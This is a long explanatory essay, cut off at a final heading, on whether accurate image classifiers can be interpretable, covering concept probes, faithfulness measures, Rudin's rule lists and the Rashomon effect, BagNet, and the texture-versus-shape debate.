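# Can accurate classifiers be interpretable? Concept-based explanations and what they establish

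## What it means to explain a classifier by concepts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. The most accurate ones are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples, and nobody can see by inspection how their millions of learned numbers turn pixels into a label. Concept-based explanation is a family of methods that describe such a model using concepts, which are properties people can name and recognise in an input, such as a curved beak, a dog's muzzle or stripes. Some of the methods attach concepts to an existing model, and others build the model around concepts from the start. With both kinds, the description may not be true of the model, and much of the research is about how to check whether it is.

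### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a 32-by-32-pixel image. A filter, a block of 5 × 5 × 3 learned weights, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies each of the 75 weights by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The results form a 28-by-28 map of where the filter's pattern occurs, so six filters produce six maps.

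Each map belongs to one unit of the layer, and the layer's activation is all the numbers it produces for one image. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps (usually after setting negative values to zero), so a number deep in the network depends on a larger patch of the photograph than a number near the start. That patch is the number's receptive field. First-layer filters tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since 2021, a design from language processing, the transformer, has largely replaced them, but transformers also have layers and activations and end in class scores.

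The final step is often simple. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wrote it out for networks that pool each unit's last map into a single number. If $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$, then $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$ is the unit's total, and the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

where $w_k^c$ is the weight that training gave unit $k$ for that class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Anyone can list the terms of this sum. What they cannot do is say what unit 417 responds to, and the networks in that paper had 1,024 such units.

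Accuracy is the share of test images, kept out of training, on which the top-scoring class matches the label. On the ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 classes, researchers also count how often the right label is among the five highest-scoring classes. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the first guess of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, was wrong on 31.9% of the validation images, and all of its top five guesses were wrong on 11.3%. Both figures measure only whether the answer is right, so a model that recognises a bird by the branch under its feet scores as well as one that recognises the plumage, provided the test photographs contain the same branches.

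### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are black boxes in the first sense even when every weight is public.

One response is a post hoc explanation, which leaves the trained model unchanged and describes it afterwards. The other is a model that is interpretable by design, which computes its prediction from parts that people are meant to understand, such as a short list of rules or a handful of named features. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) chose the post hoc route in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* because people who already have a working, accurate model may not want to replace it.

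Rudin thinks this is a mistake where the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would simply be the model, and one could throw the original away, so any separate explanation must go wrong somewhere. Worse, it can match the outputs and still give the wrong reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and make no explicit use of race. All three correlate in the data. A second model could therefore imitate the first quite closely with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule as the reason for the prediction would be misled. (Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, a claim that depends heavily on the kind of data.)

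A similar problem affects models designed with a layer of named concepts. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConceptSMILE* that such a model can still pass hidden information about the class through that layer, or react to an artefact that happens to accompany the concept. The designer intends the layer to represent the named concepts, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

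### Where a model looks and what it finds there

Before concepts, the usual post hoc explanation of an image classifier was a heatmap. The class score above yields one directly. Swapping the order of the two sums gives a value for every position,

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),$$

and these values add up to $S_c$. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, they show which regions raised the score. For one picture of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. Other heatmaps discriminate less. Rudin reproduces a pair for a single photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same.

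Even a good attribution map shows only which parts of an image mattered to the model. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird classification, where heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whichever species the model predicts. A bright patch on the head could mean that the model uses the colour of the crown, a stripe through the eye or the shape of the beak. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also objects that people have to guess which features the model picked up, and may guess wrong. Kim and colleagues added that each heatmap covers only one picture, so supporting a claim about all zebras means inspecting many pictures, and that users cannot ask about a property of their own choosing.

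Concept-based explanations let an analyst collect pictures of striped things and ask how much stripes matter to the class "zebra" as a whole. It is less clear whether the answer helps people. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked participants to predict a model's output. Participants were right 64.8% of the time on average with explanations made of eight concepts and 60.0% with example pictures instead, a small gap given how widely individuals varied.

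### Four questions about any concept explanation

The claim that a model recognises zebras by their stripes can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

The standard way to test whether a concept can be read from a model's activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from those activations. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying a model's internals, a linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ from the activations $h$ of one layer. A probe can be accurate whenever the activations contain the information, even if later layers never use it. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network on photographs of skin lesions, then audited it with photographs into which they had pasted the image of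 a microscope lens, increasingly often on melanomas. The lens never appeared in the training photographs, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. The probe's importance score for the lens still rose as lens and melanoma became more correlated in the audit photographs, reaching up to 12% of the total across all the listed concepts and classes.

The name given to a unit can depend on the pictures used to choose it. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of one scene classifier with two different collections of annotated pictures, and 60 of the units received very different names. One was "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Naming is even harder when concepts are correlated. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail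 70% of the time. They found the direction in the activations that best marked each concept, then adjusted the directions with a penalty that pushed them towards right angles to each other. The adjusted directions were almost perpendicular and still separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it nearly as well as before. Quite different directions can therefore identify the same type of beak, and a probe's accuracy does not establish which one should be named after it.

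To test whether changing a concept changes the prediction, a researcher has to intervene, either by occlusion (hiding or blurring part of the picture) or by ablation (switching off a unit or direction inside the model). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used ablation in language models. It compared features that both the probe and the model's output depended on with an equal number that only the probe depended on. Switching off the shared features flipped the output substantially more often.

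The listed concepts may not be enough to explain a prediction, because a model can respond to stripes but depend mostly on something nobody listed. Rane and colleagues therefore report how much of the variation in a layer the supplied concepts leave unexplained. Alternatively, a model can be designed to be interpretable, as in *FaCT* (2025), an image model whose class scores are made up entirely of contributions from its own concepts. Someone still has to work out what each of those concepts is.

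### A worked example: wing bars

A hypothetical bird model scores one species by head pattern alone. Its activations record whether the head pattern is present and contain nothing about the wings. The species also tends to have wing bars, pale stripes across the folded wing. In a set of 100 photographs, the head pattern and the bars are both present in 48 and both absent in 47, so they match in 95. Of the other 5 birds, 3 have only the head pattern and 2 have only the bars.

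A researcher trains a probe to detect wing bars. The most accurate rule it can learn is to output yes whenever the head pattern is present. This is right for 95 of 100 birds and wrong for the five that have only one of the two features. Always giving the same answer would be right for 50, so the probe looks excellent. But covering the wing in every photograph changes neither the species score nor the probe's output.

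Suppose the researcher switches off the direction that the probe found inside the network instead of covering the wing bars. The species score drops because that direction actually encodes the head pattern, but the researcher could take the drop as proof that wing bars matter. The list {wing bars} also nearly suffices, since the rule "predict this species when there are wing bars" reproduces the model's decisions in 95 photographs out of 100. An explanation can therefore do well on readability, ablation and sufficiency while naming a part of the bird that the model ignores. Rudin's rule about race has the same structure. The researcher can expose the error with a picture that shows one feature without the other, either because the bird is unusual or because a grey patch covers the wing.

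Covering the wing can also mislead. For a different model, either the head pattern or the wing bars might be enough evidence. Its score would also stay the same with the wing hidden, because the head pattern would still be visible, but it would be wrong to conclude that the wing bars have no effect.

### Rival measures of faithfulness

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it convincing. They measure faithfulness in many ways, and the measures can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures for explanations that weight or select input features. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the model's score that the weights predict and the actual change when the input is altered. Sufficiency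 is the drop in the model's score when only the selected features remain. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed.

The proof that the measures disagree uses a toy model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof compares three explanations, and the last two measures use only the two features that each explanation weights most.

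| Weights on features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each measure, and the one that gets each single-feature effect exactly right scores worst on the other two. The features interact. Feature 1 adds 12 points when the other three are present, yet features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone states what the explanation claims. The claim that a prediction depends on certain features should be tested separately from the claim that those features are enough for the prediction.

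The proof concerns input features, but measures for concepts have much the same form. *FACE* (2025) scores concept explanations by deletion, which tracks how accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed from the activations, and by insertion, which tracks how fast accuracy recovers as they are added back to a blank. Concepts probably sometimes interact in the way those four features do. Removal also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of any drop in accuracy.

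### The bird photographs

Checking whether a "wing bar" score responds to the wing requires photographs with the wing marked. The usual source is the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which Wah, Branson and colleagues assembled from Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011). It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 photographs for most species. Paid online workers marked the positions of 15 body parts, with five workers assigned to each photograph. Workers also described each bird by choosing from 28 groups of attributes, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Together, the groups contain 312 yes-or-no attributes.

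*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) reports a split of 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs. In 2011, Wah and colleagues' baseline identified the correct species in 10.3% of whole photographs, and a second baseline, given the true part locations, did so in 17.3%. Random guessing would be correct 0.5% of the time. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of the pictures also appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have been trained on part of the test set.

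CUB's attribute labels contain many errors, but it remains the standard dataset for testing concept models on photographs, and the wing-bar problem occurs there too. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on only the workers' attribute labels for each photograph, and the best of them named the species 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models report more than 70%. Some of the difference may come from legitimate visual detail that a yes-or-no label cannot record, but some of it does not. In one model, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts relied on the bird's head. That model computed each concept score from one small patch of the photograph and learned from labels shared by every photograph of a species.

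## Short rule lists and the argument that many good models exist

The belief that readable models predict less well predates deep learning. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma" and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist whose objections to post hoc explanation came up earlier, thinks he was wrong about a very large class of problems. Most of her evidence comes from tabular data, such as criminal records and credit histories, so it is unclear how much of it applies to photographs.

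One reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is that requiring a readable model restricts the choice. If a large family of models includes every short rule list, its best member fits the training data at least as well as the best short rule list does. On new data, though, the restriction can help, since a flexible model may have fitted chance patterns in the training examples. The other reason is historical. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, and that networks which learned their own features then performed better. Those networks seem to rely on patterns that are complex, spread over many numbers and very hard to write down. Crook and colleagues examine the modest claim that,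 for some real-world tasks, better performance necessarily means less explainability.

Rudin replies that when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well. She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of a readable model. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

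### Predicting new charges with three rules

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret and takes in more than 130 factors. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, tried to match it with a list short enough to memorise. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published on people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% faced a new charge within two years. One of the resulting lists reads:

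1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The first rule that fits determines the answer. A 19-year-old man with no prior offences gets a "yes", and a 30-year-old woman with three prior offences gets a "no".

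An algorithm called CORELS wrote the list. It started from 13 yes-or-no features, which the researchers combined into about 122 candidate conditions, and looked for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training records misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.005$, an extra rule must correct at least 0.5% of the training records, or about 31 of the 6,217 people. Three of the 122 conditions can be ordered in roughly 1.8 million ways and four in more than 200 million, so checking every list soon becomes impractical. CORELS instead builds lists from the top down. The first rule that applies to a person determines their prediction, so adding later rules can't correct a mistake about them. The error from these permanent mistakes plus the penalty so far is therefore a lower bound on the score of every longer list that begins the same way. If that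 bound is no lower than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards the partial list and all its extensions. When nothing remains to check, the best list found is provably the best of its kind on the training data.

On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of people held out of training and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. Angelino and colleagues also ran eight other algorithms, including random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) and support vector machines, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. A list of two rules about age and prior offences did about as well, even without sex as a feature.

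None of these models predicts well. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would be right 54% of the time. COMPAS is also not an ideal comparison, since Rudin herself says experts designed it and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The tie with the other algorithms is better evidence, but they ran mostly on default settings and used only a handful of yes-or-no features, which contained little that a short list would miss. However, COMPAS used far more information and did no better.

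A readable model can still be unfair. When the researchers included race as a feature, no optimal list used it, yet the lists had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones, as did COMPAS. With the list, at least, readers can see the likely reason. The list uses age and prior offences, and the black defendants in these records tended to be younger and to have longer criminal histories.

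### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Ties like this are common. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in a published comment on the 2001 article that his simple scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that the case was an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks it was the norm, and that Breiman missed this because his only simple models were linear models and trees grown with a rough heuristic.

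She explains the ties with Breiman's own idea of the "Rashomon effect", the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. He named it after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on a dataset from the same company, now called FICO, where the task is to predict who will default on a loan.

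| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% |

A single decision tree with seven endpoints also reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a contest in explaining black-box models, assuming that no interpretable model would be accurate enough.

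The models in the table get similar results in different ways. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time and measured how much each model's loss (a numerical penalty for errors) increased. Scrambling the revolving debt column raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not change the additive model's loss. Finding that one accurate model depends on a feature therefore does not show that accuracy requires it, and the same caution applies to concepts in an image classifier.

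The *Rashomon set* makes the idea precise. For a family of models $F$ and a tolerance $\theta$, it is

$$\hat R(F,\theta) = \{ f \in F : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta \},$$

where $\hat L$ is the average loss on the training data and $\hat f$ is the best model in the family. If loss simply counts errors, the best model errs on 30% of cases and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that errs on 31% or less. The *Rashomon ratio* is the fraction of the family that belongs to the set.

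### Why a large set should contain a simple model

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, consider a complex family of models $F_2$ that contains a simple family $F_1$. For example, $F_2$ might be all linear scores, and $F_1$ those with only a few whole-number weights.

Their first theorem assumes that at least one simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one, meaning that its expected loss on new data is within $\gamma$ of $L^*$, the lowest that $F_2$ can achieve. Suppose an analyst searches only the simple family and picks the model $\hat f_1$ that fits $n$ training examples best. Then, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

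$$\text{training loss of } \hat f_1 \;\le\; L^* + \gamma + b\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(2n)},$$

where $b$ is the largest possible loss on one example. The proof is short. The chosen model fits the training data at least as well as the good simple model does, and the training loss of that good model is unlikely to be far above its expected loss. For 6,217 examples, $b = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the last term is about 1.9 percentage points. A companion inequality limits how misleadingly low the training loss can be, and it depends on the number of simple models rather than the far larger number of complex ones.

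The argument now depends on whether a good simple model exists. If the simple family were a random sample of the complex one, a large Rashomon set would make this very likely. With 100,000 complex models, 1% of them good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models. But nobody obtains rule lists by random sampling, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial.

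The packing argument replaces chance with geometry. It needs a measure of distance between models and two assumptions:

- Every complex model lies within some distance $\delta$ of a simple one.
- The loss is smooth, so a small change to a model changes its loss only a little.

We now fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as possible inside the Rashomon set. The centre of each ball is a complex model, so by the first assumption the ball contains a simple model. The balls do not overlap, so these simple models are all different. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a bigger set generally has room for more balls.

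For example, suppose the complex models are the points on a line from 0 to 100 and the simple models are the multiples of 10, so that $\delta = 5$. If the good models run from 33 to 58, two intervals of length 10 fit side by side in that range, and it contains two simple models, 40 and 50. If the good models run only from 41 to 49, no interval of length 10 fits, and the range contains no simple model.

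A large set of good models may contain no simple ones. If the simple models are at the multiples of 10 on a line, the good models could fill the stretches from 1 to 9, 11 to 19 and so on, covering 80% of the line, and miss every simple one. But if performance changes smoothly along the line, the simple model at 10 can't be much worse than the good model at 9, which is only one step away.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that readable models can come close to more complex ones. This is plausible for decision trees, since shallow trees approximate deeper ones fairly well and any boosted collection of trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. It is much harder to name a readable family of models that approximates everything a deep network can compute from pixels.

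### Objections, and the appeal to noise

Crook and colleagues accept much of Rudin's criticism of black boxes but think the Rashomon argument is weaker than it sounds. They say she has not shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models. A decision tree also becomes unreadable if it grows big enough. Even when we can prove that a good simple model exists, finding it can take an extremely long time, because finding the best decision tree is computationally hard in general.

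Some of these objections now have answers. The packing argument connects large sets of good models to simple models, but only where its assumptions hold. Rudin counts a model as simple only if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Computing time is now a much weaker objection for tables of moderate size. An optimising algorithm found the seven-endpoint tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds, and another program can list every near-optimal small tree for a dataset.

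Crook and colleagues also argue that if one team may spend months engineering features for a readable model, a fair comparison would give another team the same time to reverse-engineer a black box. They would treat development time as a third quantity in the trade-off. Rudin agrees that readable models take more work but replies that, in high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Her reply justifies the extra work, but it does not show what equal effort on the black box would have achieved.

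Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets should be large because outcomes are noisy. Two defendants can have identical records, and one is charged again while the other is not, so no model that uses only the records can be right about both. This noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, and complex models then do noticeably worse on new data than on their training data. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler family, in which a larger fraction of the models are close to the best. Applying the packing argument to this family can then lead to an even simpler one. Because the analyst decides to make the switch, the size of the Rashomon ratio partly reflects how people work.

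### A comparison on 216 tables

*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026) tested interpretable models on a much wider range of data. The researchers took 216 real datasets from a public collection, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for yes-or-no classification. They compared nine methods on the first group and seven on the second, with some methods used on both. For each dataset, they trained on half the records, tuned the settings on a quarter and tested on the remaining quarter, using four different splits in turn.

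The explainable boosting machine came first in both groups. It adds up a separate learned curve for each feature, and optionally some terms for pairs of features, so a person can plot each contribution. In classification, the other methods performed similarly, except for naive Bayes, which was clearly last. As Rudin's account predicts, the classifiers tended to perform alike on the noisier datasets, where a record's nearest neighbour often has the opposite label.

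Ordinary trees of limited depth did slightly better here than optimised trees, which fits less well with her claim of a "world of difference" between old-fashioned trees and optimised ones. However, the optimised trees were much smaller, and a time limit on training may have worsened their performance.

The study included no black-box models, so it provides little evidence about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and others in which black boxes were the most accurate on 14 of 20 datasets, by a small margin over the best interpretable models. On tabular data, then, interpretable models often seem to be slightly less accurate.

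### What this implies for recognising objects

Rudin herself concedes in her 2025 article that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems with little noise, such as those in computer vision. If a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. She adds that extremely complex neural networks dominate such problems but have made little difference on noisy ones.

The noise argument gives no reason to expect a short, accurate rule list for recognising objects, but it doesn't rule one out. Handwritten digits have almost no noise, yet nearly every method does well on them because the classes are far apart. A short, accurate rule list seems less likely for two hundred bird species, some of which differ by little more than a wing bar.

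It is harder to find an accurate short summary of an existing classifier, because the summary must reproduce the model's own outputs, which contain no noise and come from a complicated function. Rudin and colleagues say that Rashomon sets can be extremely small here, and that a simpler imitation will generally lose accuracy.

Concepts may solve part of the problem, since a list of attributes turns a photograph into a row of a table. The Rashomon argument could then apply to the step from attributes to species. But it wouldn't show how to get the attributes from the pixels, or whether the attributes are sufficient to identify the species. The workers' labels for the Caltech bird photographs were insufficient.

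Some image problems are noisy, however. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report of a talk by Rudin, describes a black box that used mammograms to predict who would develop breast cancer years later. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well. Whether someone will develop cancer is uncertain even when the image is sharp, so this task is closer to predicting new charges than to recognising a chair.

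The philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is genuine only if it is impossible to have both and the choice between them is hard, with neither option clearly better overall. They know of no proof that such a trade-off exists in general, and they doubt that one will be easy to find, because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. The choice is sometimes easy, as when researchers want to predict the shapes of proteins and will check the predictions by experiment, so they can take the most accurate model.

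Grote and Buchholz accept that Rudin's simple models can be both accurate and interpretable on structured data. But they point out that machine learning helps most where the data are unstructured and individual features, such as pixels, mean little. For images, Rudin recommends a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. This is still a deep network, and Grote and Buchholz observe that calling it interpretable changes the meaning of the word. The network shows which parts it matched, but it calculates their similarity using millions of learned numbers, so a reader can't check every step as they could with a three-rule list.

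## Accurate classifiers that use small patches and invisible patterns

When a network has too many learned numbers to check step by step, its designers can still make the last step simple. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes one such classifier, BagNet, which scores small patches of a photograph separately and then averages the scores. BagNet does well on ImageNet even though it ignores how the patches fit together. Other research has found that patterns too faint for people to see can also support accurate classification. In both cases, a list of the parts that people would name can leave out what the classifier uses.

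### Adding up evidence from patches

The idea behind BagNet is older than deep learning. Bag-of-features models counted how often each of a fixed set of small visual patterns occurred in an image, ignoring their positions, and passed the counts to a simple classifier. The best of these models included the correct ImageNet label in their top five predictions about 75% of the time.

BagNet learns its patterns instead. It is a modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which cover a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. They built three versions, in which each final activation depends on a square patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide from a photograph 224 pixels wide.

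For each patch $p$ the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, $h_p$. A weight vector $w_c$ for each class turns this list into a score, and the score for the whole image is the average over all $P$ patches:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} w_c \cdot h_p .$$

This is nearly the same sum as the one behind the "dome" and "palace" heatmaps, but in BagNet each term depends on only one patch. In the earlier sum, an activation at one position could depend on pixels far away, so a bright region on the map did not prove that the evidence came from that region.

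*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis, Brendel, Bethge and colleagues, 2018) compared the three versions with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Model | Patch as share of image area | Right label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge's own figures are slightly higher, at 80.5% with 17-pixel patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet, a leading network of 2012. BagNet-33 still misses the right label almost twice as often as ResNet-50 does, and it processes about 155 images a second, compared with ResNet-50's 570.

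### Fingers as evidence for a fish

To see what BagNet had learned, Brendel and Bethge collected the patches that gave each class its highest scores. For the tench, a freshwater fish, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers often hold the fish up in photographs, so fingers predict the label well. BagNet recognized book jackets by their printed text, which led it to confuse them with T-shirts and websites, and flamingos by their beaks, which led it to confuse them with storks. It recognized bridegrooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck. In one photograph of a cleaver, the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like the edge of an apple, and BagNet labeled the image "Granny Smith".

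In the toy model, three measures of faithfulness disagreed because features interacted. BagNet's explanations have an unusual advantage because changes to regions more than a patch width apart do not interact. Hiding several such regions therefore lowers a class score by exactly the sum of their separate effects. But the same property means that five unconnected wheels would give the model more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle does.

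BagNet is interpretable in how it combines evidence from patches into a decision, which is the only sense in which Brendel and Bethge use the word. But a deep network still computes the 2,048 numbers for each patch, so a person who sees fingers on a green background has to guess, as with a heatmap, whether the skin colour, the outline or the green mattered. Some patches, such as the join between suit and neck, also have no ordinary name. I still think the patches are useful because they can reveal evidence that people would not think to look for. Someone listing concepts for recognising fish would include fins and scales, but probably not fingers.

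BagNet also seems to rely on similar parts of an image to ordinary networks. Brendel and Bethge used its heatmaps to choose 100 small squares, together covering about an eighth of the image, and masked them in the images given to ResNet-50. With heatmaps from the 17-pixel version of BagNet, the average probability of ResNet-50's leading class fell to 0.26. With the best of four standard attribution methods, all of which had access to ResNet-50's internals, it fell only to 0.38. However, while parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted in VGG-16, an older network, they interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks. So although BagNet's sums are exact for BagNet itself, they are only a rough guide to ResNet-50.

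### The dispute over texture and shape

If small patches are enough to classify an image, networks may be recognising textures rather than shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. When they gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant. They tested people and ResNet-50 on 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

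The preference for texture came partly from the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. It still had the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. BagNet-9, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, had the right label in its top five for only 10.0% of them.

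*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found faults in the test behind the view, widely accepted for several years, that networks rely on texture and people on shape. The repainting carried over colour and bits of outline along with texture. It also covered the background as well as the object, so the texture class took up more of the image. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

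They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape, and did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape. They also smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions.

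| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mostly on local shape. This fits BagNet's patches well, since fingers, beaks and letters are small shapes. But the results don't rule out that ResNet-50 also relies on texture. Smoothing reduced the basic version's accuracy by a fifth and had almost no effect on people's, and by the researchers' own measures a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture in place. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, as they acknowledge, so lost shape may not explain all of the drop to 28%. The features that networks rely on also vary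 with the task. Networks trained on satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture, and networks trained on medical images more on colour.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both sides. People often disagreed about which texture a repainted picture was meant to show. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers also doesn't measure how well a network recognises either, since 8% and 2% give the same ratio as 80% and 20%. They say that Burgert's team did not fully account for fine texture. Their test uses separate shape and texture pictures, which people recognise more consistently, and measures how highly the network ranks the right answer among all the classes. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the repainted pictures. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained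 in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be sensitive to both shape and texture.

*The Shape of Events* (2026) still reports results on the old test, alongside results on shuffled and rotated patches. The general claim that convolutional networks rely on texture now looks too strong, but the older ones did depend on small details much more than people do.

### Training on patterns nobody can see

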